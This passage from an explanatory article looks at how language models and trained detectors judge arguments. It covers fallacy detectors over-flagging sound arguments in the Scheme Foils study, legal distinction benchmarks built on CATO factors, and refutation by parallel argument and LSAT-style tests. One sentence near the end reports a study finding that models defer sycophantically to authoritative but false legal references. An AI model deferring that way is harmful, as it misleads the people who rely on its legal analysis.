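Singh and colleagues therefore made the missing arguments and released them as Scheme Foils. They started from CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles that covers eight fallacies. Each fallacy uses an argumentation scheme and fails one of that scheme's critical questions. For instance, a comment that cites a talk-show host on climate change fails the question of whether the source is an expert, while one that cites a climatologist passes it.

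For each fallacious comment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a sound argument. The argument had to keep the comment's scheme, conclusion, casual tone and approximate length without reusing its wording. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the results and rejected 128, nearly all because they had not kept the scheme. Singh and colleagues call the remaining 655 arguments "matched".

A detector might flag these arguments for reasons unrelated to the scheme, perhaps because machine-written text is odd or because carefully written arguments are harder to judge. To rule this out, Gemini also wrote a control for each comment, on the same topic and of similar length but with a different scheme. If the original comment cited a bogus expert, the control might generalize from a large survey. A detector that reacts to odd writing should treat the matched argument and the control alike, while one that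 reacts to the scheme should call the matched argument an appeal to authority and the control a hasty generalization, even when both are sound.

The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own sound comments and 58.9% of the matched arguments as fallacious. It labelled the controls with the fallacy that matches their own scheme 85.9% of the time, and with the original comment's fallacy only 0.4% of the time. So it had learned to identify which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it properly. Its errors on the benchmark's own test fit this. When it misclassified a fallacious comment, it called the comment sound 77% of the time, rather than naming the wrong fallacy.

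To check that Gemini's "sound" arguments were sound, three people who didn't know the detector's verdicts judged 72 of the matched arguments and accepted 67. ModernBERT flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 accepted arguments from CoCoLoFa, so unsound arguments explain very little of the result. The controls were less reliable. Another panel accepted only 31 of 40, so the raw share of controls that ModernBERT flagged, 93.5%, is not a false-positive rate.

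Singh and colleagues also found 13 sound arguments written by people that used one of the eight schemes. ModernBERT flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used none of the schemes. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding and doesn't rely on Gemini.

The effect varied. The gap between how often matched arguments and controls got the original fallacy's name was 73 points for one fallacy but only 11 for appeal to nature. In Argotario, ModernBERT flagged three of 44 sound generalisations. Singh and colleagues also warn that the 58.9% figure does not predict how a detector would behave in use, because writing the arguments differently would change it.

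The Touché 2026 shared task, a contest in fallacy detection, gives some idea of how much the number can move. Its organisers chose 473 sound arguments from Reddit because each resembled one of the same eight fallacies. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained detector on them:

| Sound arguments from Reddit | Flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary comments | 16.3% |
| Touché 2026, chosen for resemblance | 26.2% |
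| Matched arguments, written to pass the critical question | 42.9% |

Choosing arguments because they resemble a fallacy thus produced about a third of the increase that writing matched arguments did. The items also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Polished writing probably does not explain the remaining gap, because the detector flagged the raw Touché comments almost as often (24.6%) as versions rewritten to stand alone.

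### What happened with Claude and Qwen

ModernBERT is small and was trained on a benchmark that lacked the hard cases, so it was unlikely to learn to handle them. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues gave the same CoCoLoFa items to three general-purpose models that they had not trained on the benchmark. The models' thinking modes were off. Singh and colleagues listed the eight fallacies in the prompt and asked the models to answer with one of them or "none", without explanation. In a separate run, they asked only whether the argument contained a logical fallacy, yes or no.

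| | Ordinary sound comments flagged | Matched sound arguments flagged | Gap, in points | Gap with the yes-or-no question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

When the prompt listed the fallacies, both Claude models flagged matched arguments more often than ordinary comments, but by a much smaller margin than ModernBERT did. Qwen flagged the two at almost the same rate. All three models still tended to name the scheme when they flagged something. They gave controls the fallacy name that fit the control's own scheme 70 to 86 points more often than the name of the original fallacy.

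With the yes-or-no question, the gap reversed, and both Claude models and Qwen flagged the matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the list, which requires a model to name a particular fallacy in order to object. An ordinary comment fits none of the eight, so the model answers "none" even if it finds the comment weak. With a yes-or-no question, it can object for any reason.

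Some of those objections may be correct. In CoCoLoFa, a comment counts as sound if the dataset's makers did not label it with one of eight fallacies, but it can still be flawed in other ways. When Helwe and colleagues relabelled older datasets, they found fallacies in some texts that had counted as clean because the earlier annotators had each checked for only one type. The matched arguments, by contrast, were written to be sound and had passed a check, so a competent judge might well flag them less often than ordinary internet comments.

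The reversal weakens the simplest reading of the study, that strong models call an argument fallacious when they see a familiar scheme. They did so more when the prompt included a list of fallacies to match against. The problem may still occur without the list. For the yes-or-no question, Singh and colleagues report only the gaps between rates, not the rates themselves, so Haiku could have flagged far fewer matched arguments than ordinary comments and still have flagged too many.

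### Whether the result carries over to analogies

Scheme Foils and Touché 2026 cover the same eight argument types: appeals to authority, majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, plus false dilemma, hasty generalization and slippery slope. Neither includes argument by analogy, so any claim that models too often flag sound analogies as fallacious for the same reason is an inference.

Phrases such as "is just like" make analogies easy to recognise, and a model that has mostly seen them in lists of fallacies could plausibly learn to treat the phrase itself as the flaw. High scores on SmartyPat-Bench don't count against this, because a model could get them just by recognising silly comparisons. Sound analogies are also harder to check than sound appeals to authority. A judge can look up whether someone is a climatologist, but has no list of the differences that matter when an argument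 compares a state to a household.

But the effect varied widely between fallacies and nearly vanished for some. The effect for false analogy could fall anywhere in that range. I expect the prompt's wording to matter at least as much as it did for the other eight fallacies.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. The flawed original could be the argument that compares the United States to a household. The matched argument would compare Lebanon to a household, on the grounds that both owe money they cannot create and so will miss payments once lenders refuse to lend more. The control would defend the same conclusion about Lebanon by citing an expert on government debt. A detector that labelled the Lebanon comparison a false analogy would have recognised the comparison without checking who issues the currency.

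### How many flags would be right

Whether a false-positive rate of 37.6% is tolerable in a model that catches most flaws depends on how common flawed arguments are. Suppose that a model reads 1,000 arguments, that one in five is flawed, and that it catches 90% of the flawed ones. The last two figures are illustrative assumptions, but the false-positive rates are Sonnet 5's, from the prompt with the list of fallacies.

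| | All the sound arguments are like the matched ones | All the sound arguments are like ordinary comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed arguments flagged (of 200) | 180 | 180 |
| False-positive rate | 37.6% | 24.1% |
| Sound arguments flagged (of 800) | 301 | 193 |
| Share of flags that are right | 37% | 48% |

In both cases, most of the flags are wrong. Rejecting every flagged argument in the first case would remove 301 sound arguments along with 180 flawed ones.

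The general formula is

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of arguments that are flawed, c is the share of flaws that the model catches, and f is the false-positive rate. With p at 0.2 and c at 0.9, the false-positive rate has to be below 22.5% before a flag is more likely right than wrong. For nine flags in ten to be right, it has to be 2.5%. Catching more flaws barely helps. Even if the model caught every one of the 200, only 40% of its flags would be right at the 37.6% rate.

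A flag is more likely to be correct when flawed arguments are more common. If half of the arguments were flawed, 71% of the flags would be correct at the same rate. A benchmark in which at least half of the items are fallacies will therefore make a detector look more trustworthy than it would be on mostly sound arguments.

### Attempts to improve detection

One natural idea is to have the model argue against a claim before judging it. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, tried this along with two alternatives. For each text, a model wrote a counterargument, an explanation of the reasoning and a statement of the author's goal. It then turned each of these into a question about the text. In the full method, the classifying model saw all three questions, ranked by how confident it had been when answering with each one. GPT-4's accuracy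 rose on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Plain prompt | With the three ranked questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda in news articles | 32% | 40% |
| Argotario | 60% | 84% |
| LOGIC | 40% | 49% |
| Covid-19 | 36% | 86% |
| Climate | 18% | 78% |

The largest gains are on small datasets. The Covid-19 set has only 154 examples in total, including those set aside for training.

Counterarguments were the least useful of the three. Questions based on explanations worked best overall, and Jeong and colleagues note that these questions did especially well on false analogies. This is possibly because a model can write a counterargument to almost any argument, sound or not, so having one is weak evidence of a flaw. An explanation has to state how the premises are supposed to support the conclusion. For an analogy, that means stating why the source has the property in question, which is also the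 first step in Bartha's method.

In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) gave models better descriptions of fallacies. Llama 3.3 explained why each training example in LOGIC was fallacious, and o4-mini condensed the examples and explanations into a few patterns per fallacy. One pattern for red herring, for instance, describes an argument that moves from the original issue to an irrelevant topic. Adding the patterns to the prompt raised o4-mini's accuracy from 61.7% to 72.2% and GPT-4o's from 62.7% to 73.2%. Standard logical forms from a reference website raised accuracy only to 63.2% and 65.4%, respectively.

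Neither set of results shows whether the models flag fewer sound arguments as fallacies. Every example in LOGIC is a fallacy, so accuracy there measures only how well a model names the type. Four of Jeong and colleagues' five datasets include a class for texts without a fallacy, but an overall accuracy score combines naming fallacies with distinguishing them from those texts. Patterns could even lead models to flag more sound arguments, because they help a model recognise the form of a fallacy, which sound arguments can share.

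Asking the model the critical questions directly is a more promising approach to that problem. In 2023 Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence wrote 14 test arguments, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven schemes, and found that the models they tested struggled to tell the sound arguments from the fallacious ones. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's 2025 method replaces the single verdict with a two-stage process built around critical questions. Singh and colleagues note that this method needs specially annotated data and two models running at once. Analogies pose a further difficulty because Walton's first question doesn't provide a test for which differences matter.

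Counterfactual training data could teach models more directly to tell a false analogy from a sound one. It pairs each fallacious argument with a version edited just enough to make it sound. For example, changing "the United States" to "Lebanon" can turn a fallacious argument about running out of dollars into a sound one. Both versions make the same comparison with a household, so a model can't judge both correctly by reacting to the comparison alone. Navyansh Singh, one of the researchers behind Scheme Foils, built edited examples like these in separate work in 2026 and found that the bias towards flagging arguments as fallacious was real and persistent. Singh and colleagues avoided such edits in Scheme Foils because a detector might react to wording left over from the fallacious version. They have not tested whether training on a more even mix of sound and fallacious arguments for each scheme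 would lower the false-positive rate.

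## Finding the differences that matter in legal precedents

Walton's first critical question leaves open how to tell which differences undermine an analogy. Lawyers in common-law countries such as England and the United States constantly face this problem. Courts there must follow a precedent, an earlier decision that binds them, when the new case is the same in all relevant respects. A lawyer who wants a different outcome has to "distinguish" the precedent by finding a difference that justifies that outcome.

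The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away some of the property held for someone else's benefit. A court orders the recipient to return it because she paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift to her disadvantage. To distinguish the precedent, the court must make a ruling that keeps the conditions of the earlier one, adds to them, and still supports the result in the first case.

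Law is a good place to test models because lawyers and judges write down which facts they think matter and why. Researchers have turned part of this practice into rules that a computer can apply. With these rules, they can check a model's answer against a fixed key, which nobody has for the household argument.

### HYPO and CATO

Everyday similarity is a poor guide to whether two legal cases are alike. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because each was dangerous without looking dangerous.

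HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built in the 1980s, compares cases at this more abstract level. It covers American trade-secret law, where a company (the plaintiff) accuses a competitor or former employee (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. HYPO describes each case by "dimensions", some of which are scales. One scale is the number of outsiders the plaintiff has told about its secret, and the more it has told, the weaker its claim.

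Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, show the program arguing both sides of a dispute over a power pack for automatic doors. For the defendant, it cites the Midland-Ross case, where the plaintiff lost after disclosing secrets to outsiders. For the plaintiff, it replies that Midland-Ross involved 100 outsiders and this case only a handful, and that the plaintiff in another case, Data General, won despite telling 6,000. It then responds for the defendant that the people told in Data General had agreed to keep the secret, while nobody had in this case. Those agreements explain why the 6,000 disclosures did so little harm in Data General, so the case supports the plaintiff less than it first seemed to.

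CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s to teach law students, replaced the dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. "The defendant bribed an employee" favours the plaintiff, and "competitors already knew the information" favours the defendant. CATO also has a hierarchy that records what each factor is evidence for. Security measures and a nondisclosure agreement, for example, are both evidence that the plaintiff tried to protect its secret. If one case has only the measures and the other only the agreement, a lawyer can argue that the difference hardly matters.

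These rules can produce decent arguments with very little legal knowledge. In *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Aleven and Ashley (1995) gave 17 first-semester law students an exam on arguing from cases after some had trained with CATO and others in a classroom. The two groups averaged 41% and 46% on the argument-making questions, while CATO's answers scored 78%.

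### The rules for a significant distinction

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, built a test for language models on CATO's factors. It compares a current case, whose outcome is open, with a precedent, whose winner is known. Let F1 and F2 be the sets of factors in the current case and the precedent. A factor f is a distinction if either of these holds:

- f is in F2 but not in F1, and it favours the side that won the precedent
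- f is in F1 but not in F2, and it favours the side that lost the precedent

Other differences don't count, because they make the old result even easier to justify in the new case.

Factors in the hierarchy link up to legal concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. Concerns link up to legal issues, such as whether the two parties had a confidential relationship. Each link is strong or weak, and one weak link makes the whole path weak. A factor gives a concern effective support if its path to that concern is strong, or if the path is weak and nothing blocks it. An opposing factor in the same case blocks a weak path if its own path to the same concern is strong.

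A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports a concern or issue for which the other case has no effective support, and can downplay it if it effectively supports one for which the other case has alternative support. The same distinction can meet both conditions, because one factor can support several concerns and issues. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it but cannot downplay it.

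### A trade-secret case worked by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rules with two small cases. Company A is suing a former employee, and the precedent is a similar lawsuit that Company B lost.

| Factor | Favours | Company A (current case) | Company B (precedent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plaintiff had no security measures | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
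| The plaintiff waived confidentiality | Defendant | Yes | No |

Security measures were missing in both cases, so their absence isn't a distinction. The waiver appears only in the current case, but it favours the defendant, who won the precedent. It gives the court one more reason to reach the same result, so it isn't a distinction either. The employee's knowledge is a distinction, because it appears only in the current case and favours the plaintiff, who lost the precedent.

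Knowledge supports the concern about notice, which in turn supports the issue of a confidential relationship. Company B had nothing to support either, so Company A's lawyer can emphasise the difference and the employee's lawyer cannot downplay it. The difference is therefore significant, and Company A has a good argument that the precedent shouldn't decide its case. Company A may still lose, because it had no security measures and waived confidentiality.

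A small change to the precedent shows how the other rules work. Suppose that Company B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, which supports a confidential relationship but not notice, and that the links from knowledge are strong. Company A's lawyer can still emphasise knowledge, because nothing in Company B's case supports notice. But the employee's lawyer can now downplay it, because Company B also had evidence of a confidential relationship and lost anyway, so the distinction is no longer significant. If the agreement were only weakly linked to a confidential relationship, and Company B had also signed a waiver strongly linked to the same issue, the waiver would block the agreement and the distinction would be significant again.

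### How the models did

Zhang and colleagues generated pairs of cases with four factors each and wrote a program that applied the rules to produce the answer key. They gave six models from 2025 253 items for each of three tasks: listing all the distinctions, judging the role of one given distinction, and finding all the significant distinctions. The prompts contained the definitions, a step-by-step procedure and a worked example. Prompts for the two harder tasks also included the hierarchy. The tasks required no prior knowledge of trade-secret law.

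The last column of the table is a calculation, explained below, and not a measurement.

| Model | Listing distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones | Expected from four independent judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% | 54% |
| Qwen3-thinking | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% | 35% |
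| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% | 18% |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100% | 30.04% | 0% | 1% |

The perfect scores for listing distinctions are less impressive than they look, because each factor was labelled with the side it favoured and the model only had to compare two short lists. For the middle task, Zhang and colleagues say they scored two answers, whether a lawyer can emphasise the distinction and whether a lawyer can downplay it, and gave credit only if both were right. But the prompt they print asks for a single verdict on the distinction's significance, so it isn't entirely clear what the middle scores measure.

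### Whether performance collapses

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance "collapses" when models have to combine the steps, but the scoring alone would produce a large drop. A model gets credit for the final task only if its whole set of distinctions matches the answer key, so a model that judges three distinctions correctly and one wrongly scores the same as a model that gets all four wrong.

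The last column of the table shows how much this could matter. Suppose each item requires four independent judgements, and a model makes each as accurately as it judged single distinctions. Qwen3-thinking would then get 0.7866⁴, or about 38%, of the sets exactly right. It actually got 34%, so the strict scoring would explain most of its low score. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 72%, which is more than three times its actual score and far above what any model achieved.

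This is only an illustration, because the number of distinctions varies between items. One example that Zhang and colleagues discuss has four, and two cases with four factors each can have at most eight. Even with eight judgements per item, GPT-5 should have got about 52% of the sets right. Its mistakes probably cluster in the harder items, which would leave more of the other sets perfect and raise its expected score further.

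GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some further difficulty with the final task. They may lose track when they have to trace many paths in one answer. The items may also have been harder, since Zhang and colleagues designed the cases separately for each task. Giving a model all the distinctions from one set of cases, first one at a time and then together, would distinguish between these explanations. Reporting how many distinctions each model missed or wrongly added would also help.

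Overlooking a single factor can make a model's answer wrong, as one mistake by gpt-oss-120b shows. In the current case, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, a factor the precedent lacked. The model classified this difference as significant because it found nothing in the precedent that served the same purpose. It overlooked that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports one of the same legal issues in a different way.

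The model was wrong by the rules in the prompt. A lawyer might be more sympathetic to its answer, because the two facts are evidence of rather different things, one that the defendant used the information and the other that the defendant obtained it improperly. In Bench-Capon's account of CATO, one factor can serve as an alternative to another only if they are "siblings" in the hierarchy, directly under the same heading. These two factors are only "cousins", so the distinction would have been significant on that account.

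### Longer reasoning on wrong answers

Four of the five reasoning models wrote more tokens, on average, before wrong answers than before right ones. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Judging one: right | Judging one: wrong | Finding all: right | Finding all: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| Qwen3-thinking | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
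| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |

Zhang and colleagues call the link between longer reasoning and wrong answers consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the reverse on both tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows almost no difference. The researchers suggest that models "overthink" problems and fall into unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that hard items both take longer and produce more mistakes. To show that long reasoning causes errors, someone would have to vary its length on the same items.

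Thinking clearly helped Qwen3, however. The thinking version scored 79% on single distinctions and 34% on the final task, while the non-thinking version scored 30% and 0%. But a large amount of thinking did not guarantee a good score, since Gemini 2.5 Flash used nearly as many tokens as Qwen3-thinking on the final task and had the lowest score of the reasoning models.

### From lists of factors to ordinary arguments

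Before these rules can be applied, someone has to read the facts of the case and decide which factors are present. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) treats this as a separate stage of legal argument, and the three-task test skips it. It can be the most contested stage. For example, the two sides might dispute whether a plaintiff that told three trusted suppliers about its process had disclosed its secret to outsiders. Bench-Capon points out that with yes-or-no factors, the analyst settles such questions in advance, whereas with HYPO's scales the two sides could argue about them.

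Aleven and Ashley call their model a simplification. Attorneys can describe the facts in their own terms instead of using a fixed set of factors, and the field has no provably correct answers. *A Note on Hierarchical Constraints* (Bench-Capon, 2023) discusses work showing that removing the levels of a hierarchy of factors can change which cases a precedent binds. An answer key built on one hierarchy therefore partly reflects its designers' choices.

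Other legal benchmarks have a similar limitation. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that good scores on these benchmarks show that a model can reason about clear legal questions after someone has done the lawyer's work of preparing them. People who represent themselves in court have no one to do that work.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognise factors in prose. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) gave three small open models thousands of short, machine-written passages about trade-secret disputes and recorded the models' activations, the numbers they compute as they process text. A simple classifier trained on these activations could identify almost perfectly whether each of the 26 factors was present. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the activations may reflect little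 more than typical wording. In one model, the most informative signal was the same for "the product could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it", which are different factors in law. The study also doesn't test whether the models use this information when they compare cases.

Newer models have had mixed results in tests on real cases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students compared its analyses of 22 cases with the Court's own. The model nearly always followed the Court's four steps, and the students rated its thoroughness in doing so between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. It correctly predicted whether the Court would find a violation in 77% to 82% of cases, but always predicting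 a violation would have been right in 77%.

In one of its failures, GPT-5.4 missed that the Court treated printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners differently from officially published books and periodicals. Outsiders could hide messages in a large stack of photocopies, and prison staff could not reasonably check every page. The model's analysis of whether the restriction was proportionate scored 2 out of 5. This is one case from a small study, but it required noticing a relevant difference that nobody had labelled, a skill that a prepared list of factors does not test.

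Two other recent studies concern related skills. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that models tend to rely on authoritative but false legal references over their own knowledge, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Such a model might distinguish two cases well but still rely on a precedent that is no longer valid. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that frontier models show considerable potential for reasoning from a judge's legal philosophy, including predicting how that judge would resolve a disputed question.

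The rules for significant distinctions apply quite well to the household argument, once someone has supplied the factors. If the household is the precedent and bankruptcy is the side that won, then "cannot create the money it owes" is a distinction, because it favours bankruptcy and is missing from the American case. A critic can emphasise it, and a defender of the analogy can't downplay it, because no other factor in the American case serves the same purpose. But a model that had only the argument's own four similarities to compare would find no distinction.

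## Arguments with the same form and different content

A critic who can't say which difference defeats an argument can sometimes still show that it is bad by giving another argument of the same form with true premises and a plainly false conclusion. Philosophers call this refutation by parallel argument or by logical analogy. Language models now score almost perfectly on exams that include matching one argument's form to another's. They can still be misled by how believable a conclusion is when they judge an argument's form, although reasoning step by step removes most of that error in the models where researchers have measured it.

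### How a refutation by parallel works

Suppose someone argues that every member of a political party is a socialist, because they all want higher taxes and so do all socialists. A critic answers that, by the same reasoning, all cats are dogs, because all cats are mammals and so are all dogs.

| | Argument under attack | Form | Parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise | All party members want higher taxes | All A are C | All cats are animals |
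| Premise | All socialists want higher taxes | All B are C | All dogs are animals |
| Conclusion | All party members are socialists | All A are B | All cats are dogs |

The critic first extracts the argument's form by replacing its subject matter with letters. The critic then replaces the letters with new content that makes the premises clearly true and the conclusion clearly false. Finally, the critic checks that each letter stands for one thing throughout and that the new argument keeps everything the original relied on.

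A valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the example of cats and dogs proves that this form is invalid. It doesn't prove that the original conclusion is false.

Juthe (2008) argues in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that this kind of refutation is stronger the more clearly the two arguments are parallel, the parallel's premises are true, and its conclusion is false. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, gives a pair that makes a weak refutation because the parallel has a false premise. The first argument is that Joe is famous and anyone famous is rich, so Joe is rich. The parallel is that Sherlock Holmes is fictional and anyone fictional is real, so Sherlock Holmes is real. The parallel's conclusion is absurd, but the absurdity could come from the false premise that anyone fictional is real rather than from a fault in the reasoning.

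### An argument has more than one form

A critic can appear to refute any argument by keeping too little of the original. *By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) gives this example: the cat is on the mat; if the cat is on the mat, the dog is in the manger; so the dog is in the manger. The argument has the valid form "P; if P then Q; so Q", but it also has the cruder form "P; R; so Q", as does every other argument with two premises. "Paris is in France; snow is white; so the moon is made of cheese" has that form too. Woods and Hudak credit the philosopher Gerald Massey with the general point that every argument, good or bad, has some invalid form.

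The defender can therefore reply that the parallel left something out. The person who called the party members socialists might say that only socialists want higher taxes. That premise makes the argument valid, and the parallel about cats no longer counts against it, because the matching premise, that only dogs are animals, is false. The critic now has to attack the new premise. The parallel was still useful because it exposed an unstated and doubtful assumption.

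The reply that an argument has an unstated premise is also open to abuse. Woods and Hudak note that an extra premise can make any invalid argument valid, since a defender can always add "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Adding a premise is fair only if the arguer plausibly relied on it and it is believable in its own right.

### Parallels to everyday arguments

Most everyday arguments, like arguments by analogy, aren't meant to guarantee their conclusions, but a parallel argument can still show that premises of a certain kind give a conclusion little support. Govier describes the method as keeping the "core" of an argument and varying the rest. In one of her examples, Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because almost all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger answered that almost all heroin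 addicts began by drinking water.

A defender of the marijuana argument could reply that nearly everybody drinks water, whereas marijuana smokers may be more likely than other people to take up heroin. That difference would be relevant if true. But the argument Govier quotes is based only on addicts and doesn't compare smokers with non-smokers, so the parallel with water defeats it as stated. A better argument would need evidence that marijuana smokers take up heroin more often than non-smokers do.

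A parallel of this kind is itself an argument by analogy, with one argument as the source and another as the target, so a critic has to defend it like any other analogy. Juthe considers the argument that there are probably no moral principles, because people disagree about what they are. The parallel is that people disagree about the exact height of mountains, yet mountains have heights. An opponent may object that anyone can check that a mountain exists. That difference is real, but the objection doesn't save the original argument, which relied on disagreement alone.

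Juthe denies that parallel arguments must share a logical form. Henry Sidgwick set out, without endorsing it, an argument for a moral government of the universe. Its premises are that people always have most reason to do what makes them happiest, that they always have most reason to do what is right, and that without such a government the two would sometimes conflict. J. L. Mackie compared this to a general who decides that the army must not retreat and must not be wiped out, and concludes that the enemy cannot be advancing in overwhelming strength. The comparison damages Sidgwick's argument even though that argument is valid and the general's isn't. Juthe infers that Sidgwick's argument has a hidden false premise. However, a valid argument needs no further premise, so it is simpler to doubt its stated premises. Mackie's explanation is that people can't treat their views about what is rational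 as evidence of the facts on which those views depend.

Critics can also answer an argument by analogy with a parallel argument. In David Hume's dialogues on religion, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably had a designer. Philo replies that it also resembles a plant and so probably grew from a seed. If the two likenesses are about equally strong, neither argument is convincing.

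The parallel to the household argument, that the sea will overflow because a bath does when the tap is left running, needs more care. Both arguments share their most basic form with every other argument by analogy, including Schaumann's correct guess that meperidine would act like morphine. A parallel that matched only that form would count equally against his guess.

To discredit the household argument in particular, the parallel also has to match the reason the source has the feature. It does this fairly well for the United States, whose power to create dollars corresponds to the evaporation that keeps the sea from overflowing. For a state that owes a foreign currency, nothing corresponds to evaporation, so the parallel fails. A critic who wants to prove that the parallel is fair therefore has to know whether the state can create the currency it owes, and could then simply point out this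 difference from a household.

Woods and Hudak find a similar difficulty in Thomson's violinist argument. They list the features that seem to justify disconnecting the violinist, including lost mobility, privacy and income, and the lack of a definite end. In their view, pregnancy in general lacks most of these features. A critic could drop them to improve the match, but then it is less clear that the person may disconnect the violinist. In *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, Alhambra (2022) accepts their basic approach but argues that it has problems when reasons have to be weighed. For instance, two arguments might rest on the same reason while only one faces a strong opposing reason.

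Additional analogies seem to strengthen an informal case, whereas a second formal counterexample adds nothing because the first already proves the argument form invalid. In *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, Botting (2017) considers this cumulative effect a good argument against treating informal analogical reasoning as deductive.

Arguing by parallel can make an audience think less of the person arguing, even when the parallel is sound. Juthe describes research by Bryan Whaley on two replies to the argument that nobody should hunt whales because some species are endangered. In one, the person replying compared this to saying that nobody should eat pork because one breed of pig is dying out. In the other, the person said directly that some whales aren't threatened. Audiences rated the person who used the pig comparison as less ethical and less competent.

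An opponent may also dismiss any parallel by saying that the two things can't be compared. In Juthe's example, a Swedish newspaper answered the claim that people with nothing to hide shouldn't mind internet surveillance by pointing out that most people lock the door when they use the toilet. A supporter of surveillance could reply that toilets are nothing like the internet. Juthe recommends presenting the locked toilet door as a counterexample to the general claim about having nothing to hide, because the supporter then has to state a better principle.

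### Law-school test questions

The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, includes questions that ask for an argument with the same structure or flaw as a given one. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collects 6,138 logical-reasoning questions, mostly from the LSAT and the GMAT, a test for business schools. One passage contains the argument that if the purpose of laws is to make people happy, there is a basis for criticising them, so if that isn't their purpose, there is no such basis. The same flaw appears in the argument that if it is raining, the street is wet, so if it isn't raining, the street is dry.

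RoBERTa-large, the best model in 2020, answered 65% of the ReClor test questions correctly after extra training on another reading test. Graduate students averaged 63% on a sample of 100 questions. The models' scores were partly due to patterns in the answer options, since RoBERTa-large could get 43% without the passage or the question, compared with 25% from guessing.

*PathReasoner* (2024) gives separate scores for the matching questions. It compares its own system, designed for logical questions, with another called Logiformer.

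| | Match the structure | Match the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logiformer | 67% | 45% |
| PathReasoner | 83% | 58% |

The test set has only about 30 questions of each type, so PathReasoner's lead is about five questions on structure and four on flaws. Both systems did worse on flaws, perhaps because the solver has to work out what is wrong with an argument before looking for the same mistake elsewhere.

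Reasoning models have since reached the top of the scale. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them, including these seven:

| Logical-reasoning questions | 633 from ten older LSATs | 50 from the April 2025 LSAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.8% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.8% | 100% |
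| QwQ-32B | 92.9% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0% | 54% |

The April 2025 test came out after every model's training data ended, so memorization can't explain those scores. Shuffling the answers didn't significantly change any model's accuracy, whereas GPT-4 tended to choose the first answer in the story tests. With thinking turned off, accuracy on the older questions fell to 95.3% for GPT-5 and 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.

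Ku doesn't separate the matching questions from the rest, but the overall scores limit how badly a model could have done on them. GPT-5 missed about six of the 633 questions. If matching questions were as common as in ReClor (6.1%), there would be about 39 of them, and GPT-5 would have got about 85% of them right even if all six mistakes were on matching questions.

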